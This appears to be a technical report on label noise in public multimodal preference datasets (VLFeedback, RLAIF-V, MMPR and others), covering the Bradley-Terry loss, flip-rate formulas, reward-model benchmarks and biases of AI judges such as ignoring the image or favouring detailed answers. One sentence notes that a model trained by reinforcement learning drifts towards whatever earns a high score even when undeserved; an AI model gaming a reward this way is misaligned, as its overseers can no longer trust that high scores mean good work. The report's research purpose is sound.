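# Noise in public multimodal preference datasets and how to curate them for reward models

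## Preference pairs, reward models and the public datasets

Vision-language models take text and images as input and reply in text. Their developers first train them to imitate example text, then push them towards the answers that people prefer. The second stage needs a measure of answer quality. When a question has one checkable result, as in a geometry exercise, a short program can supply that measure. Nobody can write such a program for "describe this photograph", so developers train a second model, called a reward model, to score the answers. A multimodal reward model scores or compares responses to prompts that contain images.

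Reward models learn from preference pairs. Each pair contains a prompt, which in this report usually includes an image, and two responses, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. Since 2023, research groups have released more than three million such pairs. People, other AI models or mechanical rules supplied the labels, and some are wrong.

### One pair

*LLaVA-Critic* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) includes a typical preference pair. The image shows a small train on a track in a park, and the question is "What are the specifics visible in the image?" One answer describes a train with six cars and some potted plants nearby. The other describes four red cars and the same plants. The label marks the four-car answer as better because the train has four cars.

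Deciding this pair requires looking at the picture, because six cars are as plausible as four from the text alone. The label is also purely relative, since "chosen" means only that a response is better than the alternative. Both answers describe the train as travelling, but Xiong and colleagues show the four-car answer graded on its own, with a score of 85 and a remark that the train is standing still. The person or model that decides which response is better is called the judge.

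### What a reward model is for

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses to a prompt and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. *DT2IT-MRM* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having three open vision-language models answer each question four times and using a reward model to pick one answer. On MM-Vet, a test of mixed visual skills, the paper's own reward model raised InternVL2.5-8B's score from 51.2 to 61.4. The choice of reward model matters a good deal. When an older one picked the answers, the score of another answering model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, fell from 57.8 to 54.9.

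A reward model can also create new preference pairs. Xiong and colleagues sample K answers to a question, use the reward model to compare every two answers in both orders, for K(K−1) comparisons, and add up the results for each answer. The answer with the highest total becomes the chosen response in a new pair, and the one with the lowest becomes the rejected response. They then train the answering model on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no reward model in the training loop.

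In reinforcement learning, the answering model writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an update makes high-scoring responses more likely, over many thousands of rounds. This is the most demanding use of a reward model, because the answering model drifts towards whatever earns a high score, even when the response doesn't deserve it. *BaseReward* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports gains on perception, reasoning and conversation tasks from this kind of training.

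### The Bradley-Terry loss

Most reward models that output a number learn it from the same formula. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns two scores into a probability: the chance that a judge prefers the first response is the sigmoid of the score difference, where the sigmoid σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training then makes the recorded labels as probable as possible. For one pair with prompt x, the loss is

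loss = −log σ( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) )

where r is the reward model's score and the logarithm is the natural one.

If a half-trained reward model scores the four-car answer in the train pair at 1.5 and the six-car answer at −0.5, the gap is 2, σ(2) is 0.881, and the loss is 0.127. If the scores were swapped, the gap would be −2, σ(−2) would be 0.119, and the loss would be 2.127. Equal scores give a loss of 0.693.

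The size of the correction depends on the slope of the loss, which has magnitude 1 − σ(gap). This is 0.119 when the model agrees with the label by a gap of 2, and 0.881 when it disagrees by the same amount. So a pair that the model ranks against its label produces a correction about seven times as large, even if the label is wrong.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding 100 to both changes nothing, so a score has no meaning on its own, and scores for different prompts are not strictly comparable. *Skywork-VL Reward* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point and excludes pairs of near-equal answers from its training set because they would only add ambiguity.

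### Discriminative and generative reward models

A discriminative reward model outputs one number per response. Its builders replace the part of a vision-language model that predicts the next word with a small "reward head", which computes a score from the model's internal state after the last word of the response. A generative reward model keeps the word-predicting part and generates its verdict as text, often after written reasoning. It usually takes both responses as input at once and ends its output with something like "1" or "2". Some systems combine the two by generating a critique first, which a reward head then turns into a number.

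Discriminative reward models are fast and need much less computation than generative ones, but they don't give reasons for their judgments as generative models can. Neither kind is consistently more accurate. In *BaseReward*, Zhang and colleagues trained both kinds on the same set of roughly 200,000 pairs. A generative model that outputs only its verdict scored 4.8 points higher than the discriminative one on one benchmark and 2.5 points lower on another. They continued with the discriminative design, mainly because it needs less computation and so suits reinforcement learning better.

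### The public datasets

Eight datasets appear repeatedly in work on multimodal reward models. All were released between December 2023 and early 2025, so their responses come from models that are now several generations old, such as LLaVA-1.5, GPT-4V and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Most were made for DPO or a closely related method, and builders of reward models later reused the pairs.

Three of the eight datasets rely on human judgment. For *RLHF-V* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2023), annotators corrected the wrong passages in answers from a model called Muffin, on average 2.65 per answer, rather than ranking answers. The corrected text became the chosen response and the original the rejected one. For *MM-RLHF* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), more than 50 annotators ranked answers over two months, and a single question with long answers took over eight minutes on average. If all the answers to a question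 were equally poor, the annotators wrote a correct one, and if all were equally good, they deliberately added errors to create a worse one.

WildVision-Battle comes from a public website. Lu, Jiang and colleagues (*WildVision*, 2024) let visitors upload an image, chat with two models side by side and vote for the better reply. Visitors chose a winner in 5,771 of the 8,076 votes in the paper. The rest are ties and votes that both replies were bad.

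Because human labeling is slow, some datasets use AI judges. *VLFeedback* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2024) collected at least four answers per instruction from a pool of 12 models and used GPT-4V, a 2023 OpenAI model, to rate them for helpfulness, faithfulness to the image and ethics. In each pair, the chosen answer is the one with the higher average rating. Four answers can form six pairs, and after ties are removed, the 82,400 instructions yield 399,400 pairs. The rating cost less than half a US cent per instruction.

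*RLAIF-V* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) avoids proprietary judges by giving a weaker open model an easier task. A language model first splits each answer into single claims, such as that a clock reads around 11:20. The judge then responds to a yes-or-no question about each claim, and the answer with fewer rejected claims is preferred. Both answers in a pair come from the same model under the same settings, to keep their styles similar.

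A dataset can also do without a judge if the way each pair is made determines which response is preferred. Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Modalities in Vision Large Language Models via Preference Fine-tuning*, built the POVID dataset this way. They used answers from the LLaVA-Instruct-150K training set as the chosen responses and had GPT-4V write corrupted versions as the rejected ones. In one example, the chosen answer places a person next to blue water and the rejected answer moves the same person to a snowy field.

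MMPR, from Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing the Reasoning Ability of Multimodal Large Language Models*, is far larger and uses two recipes:

- For about 2.5 million pairs, InternVL2 models answer a question with a known result several times. A response that reaches the known result is chosen, and one that misses it, or gives no clear final answer, is rejected.
- For about 750,000 pairs without a known result, the authors cut a response in half and have the model finish it without the image. The original is chosen and the blind completion is rejected.

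Only about 40,100 of the 113,000 samples in LLaVA-Critic-113k are preference pairs, and 5,000 of those are ties. The other 72,782 samples are grades for single answers. Xiong and colleagues took the pairs from existing datasets: 25,000 from VLFeedback, 9,400 from an older human-ranked set called LLaVA-RLHF, and 5,700 from RLHF-V. Pooling LLaVA-Critic-113k with VLFeedback therefore adds fewer new comparisons than the totals suggest.

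| Dataset | Size | Source of the responses | Who or what made the labels | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF-V | 1,400 prompts in the paper; at least 5,700 pairs later | Muffin, plus human corrections | Human annotators, by correcting errors | Yu and colleagues |
| POVID | 17,000 pairs | LLaVA-Instruct-150K (chosen); GPT-4V (rejected) | None needed: GPT-4V inserts the errors | Zhou and colleagues |
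| WildVision-Battle | 8,076 votes in the paper, 5,771 with a winner | More than 20 models | Website visitors | Lu and colleagues |
| VLFeedback | 399,400 pairs from 82,400 instructions | 12 models | GPT-4V ratings | Li and colleagues |
| RLAIF-V | 83,132 pairs | Repeated samples from one model per prompt | An open model, claim by claim | Yu and colleagues |
| LLaVA-Critic-113k | 40,100 pairs (5,000 ties) and 72,782 single grades | Mostly models in the VLFeedback pool | GPT-4V and humans for pairs; GPT-4o for grades | Xiong and colleagues |
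| MMPR | About 3 million pairs | InternVL2 models | Match with a known result, or removal of the image | Wang and colleagues |
| MM-RLHF | More than 120,000 pairs from about 30,000 prompts | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and open models of about 72 billion parameters | More than 50 human annotators | Zhang and colleagues |

Reported sizes for these datasets vary because later papers use subsets or newer releases. *DT2IT-MRM*, by Zhang and colleagues, uses 317,000 pairs from VLFeedback, 50,000 from MM-RLHF and a sample of 337,000 from version 1.2 of MMPR. The figure for RLAIF-V comes from *Skywork-VL Reward*, by Wang and colleagues, which gives the size of the released dataset.

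### Three benchmarks and their metrics

Testing a reward model, like training one, uses preference pairs, but the test labels are carefully checked. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model prefers the chosen response, so random guessing gets 50%. Three benchmarks dominate the multimodal literature, and nearly every claim about better data relies on their scores, although these can mislead.

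*VL-RewardBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2024) has 1,250 pairs in the paper and 1,247 in the version that later work uses. The 1,250 pairs comprise 183 on general requests, 749 on hallucination (descriptions of things that are not in the image) and 318 on reasoning. The general and hallucination pairs come from VLFeedback, WildVision, POVID, RLAIF-V and RLHF-V. Li, Wei and colleagues ran four small models as judges, kept the 3,785 pairs that all four got wrong, and cut these to 932 through human checking. The reasoning pairs consist of commercial models' answers to exam-style questions, with labels that GPT-4o drafted and people verified. In the paper's own tests, each model judges every pair five times, with the two responses in random order, and the majority verdict counts.

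*Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) is the largest of the three. It describes 5,211 pairs covering general correctness, general preference, knowledge, reasoning, safety and short visual questions. The public release has 4,711 pairs, which suggests that it omits the 500-pair subset on hateful memes. For long answers on general topics, three annotators judged every pair and the majority decided. For knowledge and mathematics, Yasunaga and colleagues sampled ten answers from one model, paired a right one with a wrong one, and paid subject experts 250 dollars an hour to check the reasoning behind the right one. That check removed 40% of the examples. Short questions and coding tasks use known answers from older datasets.

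MM-RLHF-RewardBench has only 170 pairs, set aside from MM-RLHF. Each prompt has several ranked responses and therefore several pairs, which allows two metrics. Acc is the share of pairs ranked correctly, and Acc+ is the share of prompts for which the model ranks every pair correctly. A prompt with four ranked responses has six pairs, and a model that ranks five of them correctly scores 83% on Acc and 0% on Acc+ for that prompt. The published Acc+ values are almost all multiples of 1/46, so the benchmark probably contains 46 prompts. If so, the BaseReward model's scores of 91.8% on Acc and 80.4% on Acc+ correspond to 14 wrong pairs across 9 prompts.

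Papers often condense the three benchmarks into one figure, and there are two ways to do it. Overall accuracy pools all 6,128 pairs and reports the share ranked correctly. Mean accuracy is the plain average of the three benchmark scores. (VL-RewardBench has the same choice internally: its "macro average" gives its three categories equal weight, and its authors recommend it because hallucination pairs make up 60% of the total.)

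Mean and overall accuracy can give very different gaps between the same two models. *DT2IT-MRM*, by Zhang and colleagues, collects scores for BaseReward and for GPT-5.2, a general-purpose model acting as judge. GPT-5.2 scores 70.2% on VL-RewardBench, 75.3% on Multimodal RewardBench and 68.2% on MM-RLHF-RewardBench, while BaseReward scores 82.2%, 72.8% and 91.8%. BaseReward leads by 11 points in mean accuracy (82.2% to 71.2%) but by only about one in overall accuracy (75.2% to 74.1%). Overall accuracy pools the pairs, and 77% of them come from Multimodal RewardBench, where BaseReward is behind. The mean weights each benchmark equally, so one pair from MM-RLHF-RewardBench counts as much as 28 from Multimodal RewardBench.

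## What counts as noise in a preference label

Papers on preference data use the word "noise" for several different problems. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compares 13 ways of cleaning text datasets and classes a pair as low-quality if its label is wrong, its prompt is poor, or both its responses are poor. *Entropy-Guided Data-Efficient Training for Multimodal Reasoning Reward Models* (Yang, Huang et al., 2026) uses one measure of a model's uncertainty as a stand-in for both wrong labels and difficult examples. These two problems need to be distinguished because flipping the label repairs a pair whose label is backwards but introduces an error into a pair that is difficult but correctly labeled.

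### Four different problems

A label can be wrong only relative to some criterion, such as "the answer that is more faithful to the image". Suppose that many careful people look at the image, apply the criterion and choose between responses A and B, and let p be the share who choose A. Four situations are then worth separating:

- A reversed label marks B as chosen although p is close to 1. In the train example, it would mark the six-car answer as the better one.
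- In a near-tie, the responses are about equally good. Each person's choice is close to a coin toss, so p is near one half.
- In a real disagreement, p can also be near one half, but each person has a firm view. Some want a short caption and others want a full one.
- In a shortcut pair, the label is correct, but a text-only shortcut predicts it too, so a reward model can fit the pair without using the image.

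Only reversed labels are label noise in the strict sense. Near-ties and disagreements look the same in a dataset with one label per pair. Telling them apart requires asking the same person twice, because people often change their answer on a near-tie but not when they have a firm preference.

Near-ties are common. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), people judged two text answers equal in 30.9% of cases when ranking them side by side, and in 40.8% when rating each one separately. Near-ties can also produce a lot of apparent noise even when the judge is neither biased nor careless. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes a simulation that draws 300,000 labels from the Bradley-Terry model, in which the better response's chance of winning depends on its score lead. Of these labels, 33.6% differed from the noiseless ones.

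The best evidence on disagreement comes from a small audit of Anthropic-HH, a text dataset of human choices between chatbot replies. Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, had three members of their lab re-label 160 pairs and note their reasons. Of the pairs on which the three disagreed, they traced 37% to different thresholds for how bad a flaw has to be before it matters, 29% to different criteria and 28% to subjective questions. Plain mistakes in the original label explained only 2%. In one pair, a user asks for software that reads books aloud. One reply asks about budget and file format and the other names a program straight away, so an annotator could choose either without making an error.

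### Hard cases

When both answers are wrong, a preference label may be arbitrary. Suppose a train has four cars and the answers say six and seven. Preferring six is correct if being closer counts, but if every wrong count is equally bad, the pair is a tie and flipping the label fixes nothing. The three re-labellers put 25% of the Anthropic-HH pairs in a "both are bad" category. The original annotators had no such option, and Yeh and colleagues argue that this pushed them to choose randomly or based on trivial details. The Bradley-Terry loss has the same limitation because it needs a winner. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using a graded scale that includes an "about equal" level.

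A right final answer can also rest on bad reasoning. For example, one response might misread a chart twice but still get the right answer because the errors cancel out, while another reads the chart correctly but makes a mistake in the last subtraction. MMPR's main recipe prefers the first response because it reaches the known answer. That label is correct for a reward model that ranks final answers, but reversed, and therefore noise, for one that grades reasoning. In *DT2IT-MRM*, Zhang and colleagues criticise rule-based labels for this reason. The problem doesn't seem rare, since 40% of examples failed the expert check of reasoning for Multimodal RewardBench.

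A preference for a longer caption with one invented object is harder to classify. Say the longer caption lists nine real details and a dog that isn't there, while the shorter one lists four real details and no errors. The shorter caption is more faithful, but people may reasonably disagree about which is more useful overall. VLFeedback averages ratings for helpfulness, faithfulness and ethics, so a longer caption rated 5, 3 and 5 would tie with a shorter one rated 3, 5 and 5. But if the judge preferred the longer caption because they didn't notice that the image has no dog, the label is a mistake even by the judge's own standard. We can't tell from the label alone whether the judge missed the error or accepted it.

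A wrong reference answer is the clearest case of a reversed label and one of the hardest to detect. If the answer key for a geometry problem gives 40 degrees when the correct answer is 50, a matching rule will reject every correct response. MMPR samples several responses per question, so one bad key can reverse a whole group of pairs. The labels are consistent with each other, and rerunning the rule gives the same result. An AI judge given the wrong key is likely to repeat the error.

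### What a reversed label does to training

In the train example, where the model's gap of 2 points correctly favors the better response, flipping the label raises the slope of the loss from 0.119 to 0.881. The larger the correct gap, the more strongly a flipped label pushes the model in the wrong direction. The ratio between the two slopes is σ(g)/σ(−g) = e^g, where g is the gap, so it grows from about 7.4 at a gap of 2 points to about 55 at a gap of 4.

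A few flipped labels can therefore outweigh a larger number of correct ones. If ten similar pairs all have a gap of 2 points and two of the labels are flipped, the eight correct labels push the gap up with a total force of 8 × 0.119 = 0.95, and the two flipped ones push it down with 2 × 0.881 = 1.76. The gap shrinks until the forces balance at 1.39 points, where each correct label pushes with 0.2 and each flipped one with 0.8. The model still ranks the responses correctly but with less confidence.

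A large reward model can also reduce its loss by memorising individual flipped pairs. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang et al., 2026) identifies this as the main failure of ordinary training on noisy data, because the memorised errors then mislead the model trained on its rewards.

### Random flips shrink preferences but keep their order

The balance point follows from a general formula. Suppose that a judge prefers A with probability p, and that some accident then flips each label with probability ε, whatever the pair contains. The recorded label favours A in two ways: the judge prefers A and no flip occurs, or the judge prefers B and a flip does. Adding the two gives

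p′ = (1−ε)p + ε(1−p)

*Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) analyzes a noise model in which each preference label is flipped with probability ε. If a response is preferred with probability p before flipping, the noisy labels favor it with probability p(1−ε) + (1−p)ε. With p = 0.9 and ε = 0.2, this is 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74. A reward model trained on unlimited labels of this kind would learn to predict 0.74 instead of 0.9. The score gap between two responses that produces a probability q is ln(q/(1−q)), so the gap that best fits the labels falls from 2.20 to 1.05.

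Subtracting one half from both sides makes the effect easier to see:

p′ − ½ = (1−2ε)(p − ½)

Flipping each label at random with probability ε multiplies the difference between a response's share of the labels and one half by 1−2ε. When ε is below one half, this factor is positive, so a response that most judges prefer still wins most of the recorded labels. At one half, the labels carry no information about which response judges prefer, and above one half, the response that most judges prefer loses most of the recorded labels.

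Flip rates can exceed one half. In *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026), human labels for a simulated robot hand contradicted the simulator's reward in 60% of the pairs in one dataset and 55% in another.

If ε is known, the loss can be corrected. Chowdhury and colleagues take (1−ε) times the loss for the recorded label, subtract ε times the loss for the opposite label, and divide the result by 1−2ε. On average, this equals the loss on clean labels. In practice ε is unknown, so they tune it by cross-validation.

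### Why systematic errors do not average out

The protection depends on every pair having the same chance of a flipped label, but real judges make more errors on some kinds of pair than on others. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking and Blunsom, 2023) found that an assertive tone skewed how many factual errors people perceived in a text. Such errors follow a pattern in the responses that a reward model can learn.

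If 10,000 of 100,000 pairs have randomly reversed labels, ε is 0.1 everywhere, every preference shrinks by a fifth, and no order changes. Now suppose the judge always misses invented objects in long captions, and all 10,000 reversals are pairs of that type. Within that group ε is 1, so the reward model learns to prefer captions with invented objects, and more data from the same judge reinforces that preference. The overall flip rate is 10% in both cases, so a single noise figure for a dataset is a poor guide to the harm. The harm depends on whether ε exceeds one half within any group that the model can recognise.

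Position bias is a partial exception. Suppose a judge errs on 5% of pairs when the better response comes first and on 35% when it comes second. If the order was random, the average error rate is 20% and doesn't depend on the responses' content. A discriminative reward model scores each response separately, without the order as input, so these errors act as random label flips in its training data. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) proves this kind of equivalence between one-sided and symmetric noise. A generative reward model processes both responses in sequence, so it could learn the bias unless its trainers reshuffle the order.

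### How much information noisy pairs carry

Random label flips leave the underlying ranking of responses intact but make it harder to recover. As a rule of thumb, N pairs with flip rate ε carry about as much information as N(1−2ε)² clean pairs.

Random flips at rate ε multiply the signal, which is the distance from an even split, by 1−2ε. In close comparisons the labels are already split almost evenly, so flips barely change their random scatter. Because the scatter of an average falls with the square root of the number of labels, restoring the original ratio of signal to scatter takes 1/(1−2ε)² times as many labels.

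| Flip rate ε | Target when p = 0.9 | Ideal score gap | Clean pairs that 100,000 noisy ones are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 2.20 | 100,000 |
| 5% | 0.86 | 1.82 | 81,000 |
| 10% | 0.82 | 1.52 | 64,000 |
| 20% | 0.74 | 1.05 | 36,000 |
| 30% | 0.66 | 0.66 | 16,000 |
| 40% | 0.58 | 0.32 | 4,000 |

If 20% of the labels in a set of 100,000 pairs were flipped, a perfect filter would delete the 20,000 reversed pairs and leave 80,000 clean ones, which would be more than twice as useful for training as the full noisy set. Real filters are far from perfect, but this potential gain is the basic reason for curation.

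Chowdhury and colleagues prove a bound for DPO with their corrected loss that gives the same factor. The error of the trained model is at most of the order of √(d/n)/(1−2ε), where d is the number of parameters, n is the number of pairs and ε is the flip rate. This equals the bound for m clean pairs, √(d/m), when m = n(1−2ε)². The proof assumes random flips at a known rate and a model that is linear in fixed features, which a fully trained neural network is not. The bound is also only an upper limit on the error, so it supports the rule but does not prove that the factor is exact.

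The rule also assumes close comparisons. For clear-cut pairs, clean labels almost all agree, so flips add a lot of scatter. At p = 0.9 and ε = 0.2, a noisy label carries about 17% of the statistical information of a clean one, compared with 36% for close pairs. The rule doesn't apply to systematic errors, which adding more pairs will not cancel.

### Error rates in text data

Most measurements of label quality come from text datasets. Agreement was modest in early work on reward models. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) cites 76% agreement with the collected preferences for summaries and 73% agreement between annotators for general instructions.

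If two judges err independently at the same rate, 73% agreement implies that each gets about 16% of labels wrong, not 27%. With an error rate of ε, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability (1−ε)² + ε², and setting this to 0.73 gives the 16%. By the rule of thumb, such labels are worth (1−2ε)² as much as clean ones, which equals twice the agreement rate minus one, or 46%. This calculation treats every disagreement as a mistake, but many are near-ties or differences in taste. It also misses errors that both judges share.

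Estimates of noise are higher when labels are compared with those of a better judge. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2024) found that human annotators matched domain experts about 70% of the time and AI annotators about 64%. In the Anthropic-HH audit, the majority of re-labellers preferred the rejected response in 25% of pairs. With only 160 pairs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 18% to 32% from sampling error alone. The re-labellers agreed with each other only moderately, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.46, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

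Automatic estimates vary much more. Pan and colleagues ran Cleanlab, an error-detection tool, on five text datasets. It flagged 1.44% of PKU-SafeRLHF, 38.97% of Anthropic-HH and 47.77% of SHP, a set of Reddit preferences. Nobody verified these suspected errors, and a figure near 50% may mainly mean that the tool could not predict the preferences.

Two sets of experiments from 2024 tested the effect of noise by adding it deliberately. Shen and colleagues randomly flipped labels in four text datasets and trained reward models with between 350 million and 7 billion parameters. With 30% of labels flipped, the models kept between 78.9% and 95.4% of their best accuracy, and their predicted probabilities moved towards 0.5, as the formula for p′ implies. Shen and colleagues' description of the datasets as "extremely noise invariant" is too generous at the lower end of that range, because a model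 with a best accuracy of 70% would then score 55%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) trained a small language model with DPO on noisy labels and measured how often its answers beat those of the untuned model. Below 30% noise, adding ten percentage points of noise lowered this win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still improved the model at 45% noise but made it worse at 50%.

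Gao and colleagues compared random flips, errors concentrated in near-ties, and errors from a judge whose scores contain random mistakes. All three did similar damage at equal rates, and they concluded that the rate of errors matters more than the type. But none of the three types depends on a recognisable feature of the responses, so the result doesn't cover systematic errors such as favouring confident wording.

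A more recent test by Afsharrad and colleagues separates the direction of a label from its strength. They trained on text pairs graded on a seven-step scale, from much worse through equal to much better. When they replaced 25%, 50% and 75% of the grades with random ones, average accuracy on the RewardBench test fell from 84.3% to 80.4%, 75.7% and 72.2%. A random grade lands on the wrong side three times in seven, so roughly 11%, 21% and 32% of the labels were reversed. Moving grades up or down by one step, which cannot reverse a preference, left accuracy between 80.8% and 84.6%, even when every grade moved.

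Nobody appears to have re-labelled random samples from the eight multimodal datasets and published the share of reversed labels in each. Zhang and colleagues call the noise in open multimodal data "substantial", which is a judgement rather than a measurement. The nearest evidence is a by-product of VL-RewardBench, whose human checkers rejected about 75% of the pairs that four small models had all got wrong. That rate can't be applied to whole datasets, because errors are far more likely among pairs on which four models contradict the label than in a random sample. The checkers may also have rejected some pairs because they were ambiguous rather than wrong.

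## Why AI and human judges mislabel answers about images

The builders of VLFeedback and RLAIF-V both used an AI judge, but one judge rated whole answers and the other checked single claims.

### How GPT-4V rated VLFeedback

For each instruction, Li and colleagues sent GPT-4V the image, the instruction, four answers and the guidelines for all three criteria in a single request, which kept the cost down. GPT-4V rated every answer from 1 to 5 on each criterion, with a short reason. The request contained no reference answer, so GPT-4V could rely only on its own reading of the image.

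GPT-4V sometimes misreads the image. In one pair, the question is whether there is an analog clock with a white frame on the wall. One answer says yes, on the right side, and every human checker agreed with it. GPT-4V missed the clock and so labeled the wrong answer as better. It gave the correct answer 1 for faithfulness and 5 on the other two criteria, an average of 3.67, and gave the answer that denied the clock 5 on all three.

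In another pair, a long answer describes two cows in a barn, mentions ear tags that the checkers could not find, and calls the picture black and white. The short answer mentions "a cow and a calf". All the checkers preferred the short answer. GPT-4V noticed that the picture was in colour but still gave the long answer an average of 4. It gave the short answer 2.33 because it saw no calf. GPT-4V also applied its criteria unevenly, since it gave the clock answer 5 for helpfulness despite a supposed error but gave the calf answer 1.

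To find out how common such cases are, Li and colleagues had volunteers judge 200 random comparisons. People agreed with GPT-4V on 76% of them and with each other just as often. On 200 comparisons from the red-teaming subset, whose prompts try to provoke harmful answers, people agreed with GPT-4V on 71% and with each other on 69%. GPT-4V was therefore about as reliable as one volunteer, with a sampling error of plus or minus six percentage points.

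GPT-4V's ratings reflect more than a preference for long answers. Li and colleagues used DPO to train the same model separately on three sets of labels, then tested it on the perception part of MME, a test of image understanding. Training on GPT-4V's ratings raised the model's score from 1,439 to 1,540. Always labeling the longest answer as best lowered it to 1,334, and always labeling GPT-4V's own answer as best lowered it to 1,210.

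GPT-4V was both the judge and one of the 12 models that wrote answers. It gave its own answers an average score of 4.70, while the next-highest model averaged 3.95. Much of that gap probably reflects better answers, since GPT-4V was the strongest model in the pool, but *MLLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) found that GPT-4V slightly favoured its own responses.

### How RLAIF-V counts rejected claims

Yu and colleagues count a claim in an answer as rejected if the RLAIF-V judge assigns a higher probability to "no" than to "yes". Each answer starts at zero and loses one point for each rejected claim. Any two answers with different scores can form a pair, and Yu and colleagues keep at most two pairs per instruction.

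In the train example, both answers wrongly describe the train as travelling. If a judge sees the image correctly, it rejects two claims in the six-car answer, the number of cars and the movement, for a score of −2. It rejects only the movement in the four-car answer, for a score of −1. The shared mistake lowers both scores by one point, so the four-car answer still wins.

Human evaluators accepted 66.7% of the preference pairs produced when the judge, LLaVA-NeXT 34B, rated whole answers, and 96.7% when it rated each claim separately. Before training, 54.5% of LLaVA-1.5 7B's image descriptions on the Object HalBench test contained an invented object. Training on the whole-answer labels reduced this to 53.1%, and training on the claim-based labels reduced it to 20.6%.

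The 96.7% isn't comparable with the 76% for VLFeedback, because Yu and colleagues accept a pair if the chosen answer is at least as good as the other. By this looser standard, VLFeedback's labels reach 92.3%. The samples may also be small, since both RLAIF-V figures are multiples of one thirtieth, as is the 90.0% for a smaller 12-billion-parameter judge.

Scoring an answer by its number of wrong claims also has weaknesses. A wrong number of cars counts as much as a wrong colour for a plant pot. Omissions aren't penalised, so a cautious answer with few claims has an advantage. Yu and colleagues counter this by dropping pairs with very short chosen answers until the average difference in length is under one word. That balances the lengths, but an answer can still win by being vague. A judge that can't see a clock in the image will also reject a true claim about it, even if the question is well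 phrased.

### Judges that cannot answer the question themselves

In *DT2IT-MRM*, Zhang and colleagues argue that a judge's preferences are unreliable if it can't answer the question and has no reference answer. The best evidence for this comes from Chen, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation*. Their benchmark, M-JudgeBench, contains 3,712 pairs built from exam-style questions about images. For one part, they picked questions that several strong models had all reasoned about and got wrong, then paired the correct answer, without any reasoning, with a long, wrong argument.

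The table gives the percentage of pairs that five judges got right in four parts of the benchmark. Guessing would score 50%.

| Judge | Right vs wrong answer, same writer | Right vs wrong answer, different writers | Bare right answer vs wrong argument | Sound vs misread image, same final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.6 | 87.2 | 23.3 | 99.2 |
| GPT-5 (thinking) | 56.8 | 67.7 | 20.6 | 96.8 |
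| GPT-4o | 54.9 | 63.6 | 4.4 | 90.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 57.7 | 80.8 | 2.7 | 90.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 46.0 | 52.5 | 4.4 | 54.8 |

Every judge did far worse than guessing when comparing a correct answer without reasoning to a wrong answer with an argument for it. Dataset builders most need help with such comparisons, but this result is a worst case, because Chen and colleagues chose the questions for their difficulty and an answer without reasoning gives the judge nothing to check.

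A judge can also mislabel answers to a question it can answer correctly itself. Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, describe a question about the name of a park, which the image doesn't show. When asked directly, the judge answered that the name wasn't shown, but when comparing answers it preferred one that made up a name. Zou and colleagues call this informativeness bias. To measure it, they compared judges' accuracy on pairs where the better answer was more detailed with their accuracy on pairs where it was less detailed. On the *MLLM-as-a-Judge* benchmark, GPT-4o was 59 points less accurate on the second group, and Gemini 2.5 Flash was 41 points less accurate. Removing the image lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by only one point.

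One proposed remedy is to have the judge first correct the candidate answers against the image, then compare the originals with the corrected text. This improved accuracy by up to 9.8%. The judge is in effect writing its own reference answer, so the method can only help with errors the judge can detect.

Later models differ widely in how much they use the image. *MM-JudgeBias* (Lee, Park and Im, 2026) had 26 models score answers from 1 to 10, then score them again with the image replaced. It reports the drop in score as a share of the largest possible drop, so a fall from 9 to 5 counts as 50%.

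| Judge | Average drop with a black image | Average drop with an unrelated image |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 91% | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (thinking) | 68% | 96% |
| o3 | 28% | 34% |
| GPT-5.1 | 19% | 30% |

At GPT-5.1's average drop, an answer that scored 9 would still score about 6.6 after its image was swapped for a picture of something else. GPT-5.1 did slightly worse than o3, an older OpenAI model, so a dataset builder can't assume that a newer model judges images better.

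AI judges now agree more often with carefully checked labels, but the improvement is uneven. In early 2025, the best judges Yasunaga and colleagues tried reached 72% on Multimodal RewardBench. *You Only Judge Once* (2026) lists Gemini 2.5 Pro at 82.4%. GPT-5.2 scores lower overall, and Zhang and colleagues found that its scores vary widely by category, from 99.8% on safety and 85.9% on short visual questions to 60.7% on general correctness and 57.5% on general preference. The last two categories are the closest to the open-ended answers in VLFeedback.

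### Position bias

The usual test for position bias is to show the judge each pair of answers in both orders. If it picks the same position both times, the position decided the verdict. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) applied this test to text judges and found that most favoured the first answer. For answers about images, *MLLM-Bench* (2023) reports that GPT-4V kept 80.3% of its verdicts when the order changed and slightly favoured the second answer.

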